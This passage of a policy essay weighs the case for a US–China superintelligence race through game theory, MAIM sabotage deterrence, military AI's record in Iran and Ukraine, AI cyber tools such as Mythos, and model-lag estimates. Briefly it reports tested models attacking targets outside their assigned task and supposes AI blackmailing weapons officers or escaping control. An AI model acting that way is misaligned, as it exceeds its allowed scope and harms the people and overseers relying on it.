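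Katzke and Futerman also warn that if superintelligence could overpower China's armed forces, the few people who controlled it could overpower the rest of the United States. Dario Amodei had come to share this worry by 2026. A hurried, secret project would leave Congress and the public little chance to set limits beforehand, and the United States might win the race but become an autocracy itself.

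### Why restraint needs a partner

Someone who accepts all these dangers may still want to race, because holding back alone could be worse. Katzke and Futerman give the example of US leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. The leaders think China building it would be as bad for them as losing control. If they care only about national survival, they will build superintelligence, even though they are accepting a 10 percent chance of ending humanity.

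Katzke and Futerman think agreement can solve this problem, because each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma. Their numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

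If the United States believes China will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11 percent. With these numbers, the United States would need only slight confidence that China will hold back, and inspections could be useful even if they missed a good deal.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 assigned to racing while the other side holds back. If that payoff is 9, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that China will too. If it is more than 10, the United States should race whatever China does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by breaking the agreement. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases and protect democracy may well put the payoff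 above 10. The two camps therefore disagree more about how good winning would be than about how to reason.

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections, because a superintelligence project would need data centres too big to hide. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project easier to hide. They also expect it to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies with millions of ordinary customers are using their models to help build the next ones.

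Nuclear history suggests what terms a rival might accept. Hatz describes research on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to that research, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. If AI follows the same pattern, China is unlikely to accept the offer Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to make when it was about to win.

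Some useful steps don't need an agreement. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share ways of controlling AI for the same reason: no country gains if its rival loses control. But sharing them may be hard. One study in Hatz's review found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology took close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

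### What the winner would do next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks supporters of an AI race to suppose that everything goes well and the United States builds AGI a year or two before China. China, now certain that AGI can be built, starts a crash programme to catch up. Gwern asks what the United States would do while it was still ahead.

If the United States built AGI first, it could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or bomb them. It could license its AI to China in exchange for good behaviour. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until Chinese AGI arrived. Gwern suspects that most racers haven't chosen among these options, and that governments would drift towards whatever was easiest. Asking the AGI for a plan wouldn't help if the only plans that work are ones people refuse to carry out. Gwern notes that after 1945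 the mathematician John von Neumann had a plan to bomb Moscow at once, which could have kept the American nuclear monopoly, but nobody was going to do it.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a settlement. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would let the United States reach the point of making such an offer, or that Washington could then impose its terms without unbearable losses. Aschenbrenner also assumes that American leaders would use their advantage to make AI safe, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that Donald Trump's administration is interested in doing so.

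A more modest reason for the United States to race is to avoid coming second, which requires no plan for conquest. If only America had AGI for a year, China might not dare invade Taiwan during that year. This benefit is real but temporary. If the fear is of what China would do with AGI, a one-year lead delays that danger by a year, and America's success may bring it closer by showing China that AGI is possible.

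### Deterrence by sabotage

Other writers think no great power would let a rival win. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that deterrence should replace the race for superintelligence. Eric Schmidt had done much to promote competition with China as chair of the national commission on AI, and so had Alexandr Wang with his newspaper advertisement only weeks before the paper.

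If a country tries to build superintelligence and dominate the world, its rivals have reason to stop it whether or not it can control the technology. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping control would give the country power over its rivals. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and a country that expects this should not attempt it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

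A government could begin by spying on a rival's project, and then bribe or blackmail an employee to tamper with the training data. If that failed, its hackers could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. Missile strikes would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. They don't think anyone could build a data centre that was safe from attack. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an enemy could sabotage it during construction.

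"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary pause because armies want the same abilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without inspections or the threat of force would fail. It also rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, since satellites would spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed. But it calls for the United States to compete in other ways, by making its own chips and drones and adopting AI throughout its forces. Under its proposal, the United States and China would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

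The threat works only if a country can tell when a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research, which they especially fear, from research in which AI helps people. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up the work of building its successors. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show how much of the research there is still done by people. Rendall and colleagues point out that even scientists with full access measure AI's abilities badly. Suppose Chinese intelligence reports in March a one-in-three chance that an American laboratory will automate its research by June. Beijing may be too late if it waits for better evidence, but if it attacks in April, it may cripple a company that was only training an improved model for office work.

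Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much, because wrecking a data centre doesn't erase copies of a model stored elsewhere or what the researchers have learned. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if laboratories became very good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

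It is also hard to know whether an attack would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a government might gamble on a cyberattack or a conventional strike because nuclear retaliation seemed unlikely. That makes the threat more believable, but it makes an attack more likely too. A nuclear power that threatens to retaliate only has to act if it is attacked, whereas a country relying on sabotage has to act before its rival's project is finished, often on poor evidence, and then hope that the rival accepts the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem, and want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

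"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper published in March 2025, answers advocates of trust by arguing that fear of sabotage can keep rival states from seeking dominance in AI, even without a treaty. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and says that it already describes the position of the AI powers, so governments only have to recognise it. Four months later, the White House published a plan whose stated aim was global dominance in AI. The plan suggests that the threat of sabotage had not yet deterred Washington, though sabotage may be happening in secret.

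## Whether better AI brings a large military advantage

Both advocates of racing and those who would deter a race by sabotage expect AI to change the military balance greatly. Past weapons programmes, tests and recent wars offer some evidence on whether it will, but most of it concerns software far weaker than superintelligence. The evidence is therefore more relevant to the Pentagon's case for racing than to the case made by people in the AI laboratories.

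### Weapons that were going to change war

American officials and contractors have called many weapons revolutionary. Herbert Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* includes four expensive disappointments.

| Programme | What supporters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), from the 1980s | Weapons in space and on the ground would shield the whole country from Soviet missiles | The government spent tens of billions of dollars and deployed none of the weapons |
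| Future Combat System, early 2000s | A network would join light vehicles, robots, sensors and precision weapons into brigades that moved quickly and knew more than the enemy | The army spent at least $19 billion before the Pentagon cancelled it |
| Naval rail gun | Ships would hit targets more than 200 nautical miles away without explosive propellant | The navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021 |
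| Airborne laser | A converted Boeing 747 would shoot down missiles just after launch | The Pentagon mothballed it in December 2011 |

The rail gun and the airborne laser failed for different reasons. The rail gun worked well in tests, but it wore out its barrels, fired slowly and needed more electricity than ships could spare. The airborne laser had a problem that better engineering could not fix. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, pointed out that a fleet of 747s would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, waiting for a missile launch.

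A weapon can also work but make little difference. Russia has attacked Ukraine with hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Lin reports that Ukrainian defences intercepted many of them and that the rest did little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

The successes include stealth aircraft, precision-guided bombs and GPS, which were also expensive promises once. Lin's list of failures can't show how often such promises fail, because he chose his examples from weapons that people had called revolutionary and that still matter today. Finding the failure rate would require counting every programme that began with such claims, since four failures out of five is a far worse record than four out of forty. Choosing only successes is just as misleading. Sheila Widnall, a former air force secretary, compared the airborne laser only with inventions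 that had already worked when she suggested that it might belong with the atomic bomb, the satellite, the jet engine, stealth and the microchip.

Even a low success rate can be good enough if the government stops failures early. The failed Future Combat System cost at least 38 times as much as the failed rail gun. A military that could end each failure at the rail gun's cost could afford many failures to get one success like GPS.

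The Future Combat System is also the closest of the four to AI. The defence-technology firms say AI is less risky than the rail gun because it organises weapons that already exist. Lin classes the Future Combat System with the physical weapons, but much of what it promised was better coordination. So at least one costly failure involved the kind of technology these firms sell, although they would say that the army bought it in the old, slow way.

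Carafano (2021), a sceptic, expected in *Why Artificial Intelligence Might Not Win a War* that AI would be of "rather limited" use in battle for as long as it relied on neural networks and machine learning, because war is chaotic and supplies few examples to learn from. AI still relies on them, yet by January 2026 every major American combatant command had Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Carafano underestimated how widely commanders would use AI, but it is harder to establish how much they gained from it.

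### Military AI, one system at a time

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, agree with Lin that nobody can sensibly judge "military AI" as a whole. Face-recognition software may mistake a civilian for a soldier, and translation software may misread a harmless local expression as a threat, but knowing this doesn't help anyone judge a program that schedules engine repairs.

Three of the successes Lin describes are similar. American early-warning satellites look for the heat of a missile launch, and machine learning helps pick faint signals out of the background. Operators can therefore detect stealthier missiles earlier and track them for longer. On one type of fighter, AI identifies enemy radars from their signals faster and more accurately than the older equipment did. The air force's maintenance software lets mechanics replace a part before it grounds an aircraft.

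In each case the sensors stay much the same and the software repeatedly handles similar problems. An enemy can't easily hide the heat of a rocket engine, and can't affect how an American fuel pump wears out. Radar is less predictable, because an enemy can change its signals.

The gains are real, but their size varies. If better maintenance raises the number of aircraft ready to fly from 60 out of 100 to 66, the air force has 10% more usable aircraft without buying any. That would be a good return on a computer program, but it wouldn't decide a war against China. A few more minutes of warning of a missile attack might matter much more.

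The best-documented failure comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find targets in drone and satellite images. An experimental program had learned to recognise surface-to-surface missiles from one sensor's data showing a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data showing several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was correct about 25 percent of the time, and it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers.

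Both the angle and the number of missiles had changed. From the side, a missile may have a distinctive outline and a long shadow, but from above it may look like a pipe or the roof of a lorry. A person who knows what a missile is can imagine it from another angle, but the program had only learned which patterns in its training data went with missiles, and many of those were probably missing from the new images.

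Its confidence scores were unreliable for the same reason. Such a score usually reflects how much better an image fits one learned category than another, so it can be high even when the image resembles nothing in the training data. If the scores had been reliable, about nine in ten of the answers given with 90 percent confidence would have been right. Instead, the program would have made about 75 confident mistakes in every 100 images. An officer who double-checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed all of them. An equally inaccurate program with reliable scores could still have helped her narrow the search.

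Engineers could fix this failure by adding images taken from above, but an enemy would then look for another failure. A squad of US marines looked for ways to fool a security system trained on how people walk. Some hid under cardboard boxes, one held a small tree in front of himself, others somersaulted for more than 1,000 feet, and the system detected none of them.

For the same reason, the amount of training data is by itself a poor guide to how well a system will work. A South Korean anti-tank missile carries software trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make a little over nine hours of cinema film, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical, while engineers can choose still images for their variety. But Maven's experimental program might have failed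 even with a million images if they had all shown one missile from the side.

### Targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Jamming created the need for AI in Ukraine's small attack drones. A pilot usually steers the drone by radio, and Russian jammers often cut the link as the drone approaches its target. Ukrainian firms therefore sell "last mile" software, which lets the drone keep following the target with its camera after the signal fails. One maker, TAF Drones, promises precise targeting even if the target is moving.

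Independent measurements of the drone software's accuracy are scarce, and how accurate it needs to be depends on its use. A drone without the software may crash when it loses its signal, so hitting, say, 40 percent of targets could be a large improvement. The same rate would be unacceptable in a weapon searching a town for soldiers.

In the Gaza war that began in 2023, Israel used AI to choose what to attack. One system, Lavender, gives people risk scores based on things like their phone contacts and how often they move house. Another, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, while Israel has described the technology as little more than a spreadsheet. A long list of targets is weak evidence that such a system works, because an army can lengthen the list by lowering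 the score that makes someone a target, without making the software any more accurate.

The largest figures come from the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, by then a product of the software company Palantir, to combine data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It calls this a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven.

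The strikes were counted, but the tenfold increase relies on an estimate of how many there would have been without the software. The total also depended on the aircraft and missiles in place, the time planners had to prepare, and the president's order for an overwhelming opening attack. The pace soon fell, and after three weeks it had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which works out at about 340 a day.

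Maven could apparently process far more than that. An opinion article from the Kurdish outlet Rudaw relays a Washington Post report that language models had raised the system's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. If that is right, American forces were striking about one target for every fifteen Maven could handle, so something else was limiting them, perhaps the supply of missiles or the number of targets worth hitting. Doubling Maven's speed would then have added very little.

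Palantir's own claims are mostly about labour. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that in 2026 one person did the equivalent in two weeks. That would reduce the labour required by a factor of roughly 650 to 1,300. The company's chief architect for Maven told an interviewer that 20 people now do the work of 2,000, a factor of 100. The two figures may describe different tasks, but neither comes from a published test. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Palantir also claims the Iran war was the first large operation really driven by AI. When Al-Monitor asked how Maven had performed in the war, Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment.

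Speed also caused harm. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a different system, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

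Officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. In earlier wars, staff could spend hours preparing and checking a proposed list of targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped them do much of this work in minutes before the attack on Iran. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that study the risk to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site.

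Officers working without AI could have made the same mistake, because the database was wrong. But hurrying left fewer hours for someone to look at a newer picture. The mistake at Minab fits Jon Lindsay's argument that good data becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier. Palantir has since added tools that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and they have reportedly found some. These tools may be more useful than further gains in speed.

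The war in Iran is reasonable evidence that AI lets a small staff prepare a very large bombing campaign. It is much weaker evidence that AI would give the United States a large advantage over China. The United States could already overwhelm the defences of a regional power, as it did twice in Iraq, and China has far more ways than Iran to jam, deceive and shoot back.

### Why cyber operations favour the optimists

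Cyber operations give the optimists their best recent evidence, partly because they meet several of the conditions that Lindsay says war usually lacks. Models can learn from enormous amounts of computer code. An attacking program can also test an approach, get immediate feedback, and repeat the process thousands of times.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that newer models completed attacks in simulated networks more often than older ones, sometimes against targets outside their assigned task. Anthropic says its Mythos model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The company has kept Mythos from general release because it is so good at finding such flaws.

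In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying. An unnamed official later confirmed to the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, but said this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time (Finley 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

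The difference matters because a flaw may be in a program that an attacker can't reach, or may give access only to an unimportant machine. Even so, the official's version is impressive, because these were some of the best-protected networks in the country and their owners had not found the flaws themselves.

The NSA takes Anthropic's Mythos model seriously. It first tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and later began to explore attacks on other countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the agency to adapt the model. The agency lost access in June during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), but by August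 it was testing Mythos again. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, quotes an official who had recently left their post and who compared giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament". But the NSA was still testing whether Mythos could get into highly protected foreign networks, the ability that would matter most in a war.

Tests can leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. A simulation may have no defenders to notice the intruder, change the passwords and unplug the machines. A government testing its own systems can give the testers access that no foreign spy would have. A Chinese military network may have no internet connection and may run software that no outsider has seen. The attack on Hugging Face partly addresses this objection, because AI agents attacked a real company that had not agreed to take part. But an AI company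 is a much easier target than an air-defence network.

Breaking in is also only the start of a military operation. Suppose American hackers get into a Chinese radar network in March and a war begins in June. By then, a software update may have shut them out. If they still have access, they may manage to switch the radar off for only forty minutes, which would be valuable only if American aircraft were ready to use that time.

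A defender can use the same model to find and repair flaws in its own systems, as Anthropic intended when it gave selected organisations early access. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks that if both sides have powerful cyber tools, each may become less willing to start a war, because neither can be sure that its own weapons will work. He adds that if only one side can repair its own flaws while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors, its conventional forces could gain a great deal, at least for a short time. Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic, though it is easier to imagine after Mythos than when he wrote.

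### Whether superintelligence could cancel nuclear deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the largest claim for AI's military value, that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Fearon rejects this claim. His argument starts from the fact that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat the enemy's army first.

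North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side decides how much nuclear risk it will accept, than a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A country that used AI to win every conventional battle could still back down against an enemy that cared more about the outcome and would accept more nuclear risk.

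To escape this situation, the country with superintelligence would need a first strike that destroyed nearly all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack.

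Destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would be hard even if each strike were very reliable. If the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, and on average two weapons survive. At 99.9 percent for each weapon, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a successful attack on the enemy's command network might disable many weapons at once, and one wrong assumption about submarines might let every submarine survive.

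The enemy would also try to make the attack harder, and many of the ways to do so don't require advanced AI. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose where to move its launchers by tossing a coin, which no computer could predict from past behaviour. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could hide bombs on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. Fearon notes that Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

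Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view can reply that countermeasures take time. If superintelligence produced decades of military progress in a few years, a rival might know what to build but not have had time to build it. Fearon grants that these delays could matter in conventional war. Delays seem less serious for decoys and random movement, which need no new science, than for new submarines or torpedoes.

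Superintelligence might also find a method that nobody has thought of. Fearon considers one that people have already suggested, in which AI brainwashes or blackmails the officers who control the weapons. He isn't sure what could stop this, but adds that nuclear weapons might then be among the smaller problems. More generally, he objects that if people can assume that AI has any power physics allows, no defence is possible and there is nothing left to discuss. He thinks racing for such powers wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with them. His objection to this way of arguing is fair, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence would lack such powers.

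Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, share the worry that even an unfounded fear of losing a deterrent could start a war. That danger doesn't make superintelligence more useful to the country that has it.

Fearon's case is strongest against the idea that a country leading in AI could count on disarming China, but it allows for a large advantage short of that. For example, he thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. On land, he expects better AI to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. If he is right, AI could determine who holds an island or a border province, but it wouldn't let either the United States or China dictate terms to the other.

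### Trials that could settle the question

Exercises could largely show how much targeting software helps. Two headquarters would fight the same opponent with the same forces and the same number of missiles, but only one would have the software. The opponent would jam signals, set out decoys and park vehicles beside schools. The other headquarters would then get the software and both would fight again, so that a better staff could not explain the result. Outside judges, like the independent reviewers Lin wants for all new weapons, would count real targets destroyed, missiles wasted on decoys, and strikes on civilians.

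The Pentagon would have to say beforehand what result would count as a large advantage. It might choose destroying twice as many real targets with no increase in mistaken strikes. Limiting the missiles matters because the war in Iran suggests that software can propose targets much faster than a force can hit them. If the software helped only when nobody interfered with its data, commanders could still use it for maintenance and against weak opponents. But it would offer little reason to race China.

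The Pentagon could also learn more from the war it has just fought by investigating a random sample of 500 of the 13,000 targets. Investigators would establish what was at each place when the missile hit, how old the intelligence was, and how long a person had spent checking it. Comparing the results with a similar sample from an earlier war would show whether Maven's speed made targeting less accurate. The department has not published any such study.

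For cyber weapons, a fair test would use a network the AI had never seen, with defenders who had the same model and were free to respond. The attackers would have to do something of military value, such as keeping a radar off during a particular hour they learned of only the day before.

Although nobody can rehearse a disarming nuclear strike or test superintelligence before it exists, the US Navy could test whether the best available AI can find American submarines at sea, using only the kinds of data the navy could collect on Chinese or Russian ones. Repeated failure would support Fearon's view, though later models might succeed. Success would alarm countries that rely on submarines for deterrence, including the United States, and the navy would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

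## Whether an AI lead lasts long enough to use

The second premise of the case for racing is that if AI gives the United States a large military advantage, American forces could use it before China caught up. Researchers have measured the gap between American and Chinese models fairly well, but they have much less evidence on how fast each military starts using new models.

### Multiple warheads and the last move

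The clearest example of the fallacy of the last move is a weapon that worked, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which let one missile send several nuclear warheads to different targets. The United States began to field MIRVs in 1970, and some officials expected them to bring a diplomatic gain too. According to the Stimson Center, a US think tank, the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told Congress that MIRVs would "help the US position in the SALT talks", the negotiations with the Soviet Union over strategic arms.

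The two countries signed agreements in 1972 that restricted missile defences and froze construction of new silos but did not limit MIRVs. That June, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, argued that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. But the Soviet Union fielded its own MIRVs about five years after the United States, and its land-based missiles went from carrying about 1,500 warheads in 1972 to almost 6,000 in 1982. It might have built more, but according to *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021), the cost of strengthening its silos held the programme back. The Soviet Union was also developing mobile missiles.

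An example shows why this made both countries less secure. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force can destroy only 500 of the enemy's missiles. If every missile has ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 200 missiles and keep 800. In a crisis, each government then has a reason to fire first, if only because it fears the other will. Submarines and bombers could still have retaliated, so a real first strike would have been far riskier than in this example. But by 1983 Kissinger was writing that there was no adequate solution "except to seek to eliminate multiple warheads", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

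By then the United States had begun a large build-up in response to the Soviet one, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The title refers to a period when Americans spent heavily out of fear that Soviet missiles could destroy theirs on the ground, a danger that may never have been real.

The Soviet response to MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads, was foreseeable, so "fallacy" may be too kind a word for the US decision to deploy them. *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, quotes Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, warning in 1967 that each side's actions "trigger reactions on the other side". Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) says it was clear that Moscow would follow. Nixon and Kissinger went ahead partly because they did not want to oppose the Pentagon and its supporters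 in Congress, and partly because a ban would have been hard to verify. Officials today could likewise expect China to match American AI and still find it easier to race than to stop.

The American lead in MIRVs lasted about five years, far longer than any current estimate of the lead in AI, yet the United States gained no permanent advantage from it. An AI lead should be easier to use. A government can do little with a better nuclear missile short of threatening to fire it, but it can use a better AI model to repair its own networks or spy on a rival without starting a war.

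### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap by counting the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the American model it matches. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a gap of six months. On cyber tasks alone, it matched a model released in February, a gap of four months.

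Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measure gaps in months. Some of their estimates compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, whose weights aren't released. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so people often quote the open-weight figures as if they measured China's position, but those figures leave out any closed Chinese model, however good. The cyber figures below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* and from a later entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

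| Source and date | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Chinese and American models, general ability |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, in five fields |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average since January | Open-weight and closed models, general ability |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Two Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models, cyber tasks |
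| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks |

Estimates of the lead can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance, including some that DeepSeek had not reported and some that were not public. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, even without meaning to cheat. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

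CAISI combines its tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. The chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, rising from 0 to 1 and equaling one half when the two match. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a question that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of getting right, GPT-5.5 would be correct about 93 percent of the time. Eight months can therefore make a big difference on hard tasks. But a gap in scores can't be converted directly into time. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a six percent difference in test results, which might take a month or a year to close.

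All these lags measure how long China took to match an old American model, and the next American model may be harder to match. In April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. That July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of attacks on browser software, it never ran code of its choice on the target, but the best American models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

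But a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A better American model does not by itself protect a hospital or a navy whose computers still run the unrepaired version.

### From a new model to a fielded one

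In a war, the lead that matters is how much earlier American forces have a working system than Chinese forces do. It equals the US lead in models plus the time China needs to field its model, minus the time the United States needs to field its own. If, for illustration, the United States has a model six months before China but takes 24 months to field it, China would erase the lead by fielding its own model in 18 months.

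| Illustration | US fields it in month | China fields it in month | American lead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both need 24 months | 24 | 30 | 6 months |
| China needs 18 | 24 | 24 | None |
| China needs 18, and AI halves the American time only | 12 | 24 | 12 months |
| China needs 18, and AI halves both times | 12 | 15 | 3 months |

China can cancel a six-month American lead in models by adopting AI six months faster than the United States. If AI helped both countries with the work of adoption, such as rewriting old software and training staff, both countries' delays would shrink, as would the difference between them, and the United States would regain some of its lead.

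The result changes more if the leading model speeds up AI research itself, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects. Suppose it makes American developers four times as fast. If Chinese developers speed up just as much once they have an equal model, they stay six months behind, but those six months now contain two years of progress at the old pace. If they only become twice as fast, perhaps because they have fewer chips to run automated researchers on, the delay itself also grows. A year after matching the first American model, they would be twelve months behind instead of six.

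This extra progress would reach the troops if their systems could accept each new model as an update, as Pete Hegseth's thirty-day target for new models would require, but not if the military spent the whole time fielding the first model. Quick adoption therefore matters even more for people who expect AI to improve itself quickly than for others, unless they think superintelligence would make existing armies irrelevant.

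### Why one military adopts faster than another

Michael Horowitz applies his adoption capacity theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The theory predicts that a military innovation will spread quickly if it is cheap and requires little reorganisation. It will spread more slowly if it is expensive, relies on technology that only the military has, changes what a force sees as its main job, or threatens the status of its most admired members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

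In 2018, Horowitz expected military AI to reach armed forces around the world quickly if the best of it came from commercial products, much as competition in steel and chemicals spread across countries in the late nineteenth century. That would narrow the US lead over many countries, including China. He expected the first country to have the most useful systems to keep its advantage for longer if they came from defence research, or needed so much computing power that only the richest countries could afford them. He left both possibilities open, and parts of each have since come true. The Pentagon now buys the same families of models that office workers use, but only a few companies can afford to train the best ones.

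Horowitz also thinks leading militaries find disruptive change harder, because it is difficult to argue for replacing a system that seems to be working. This could give China the shorter adoption time in the second line of the table. But China's forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have had little chance to learn which ideas work in combat.

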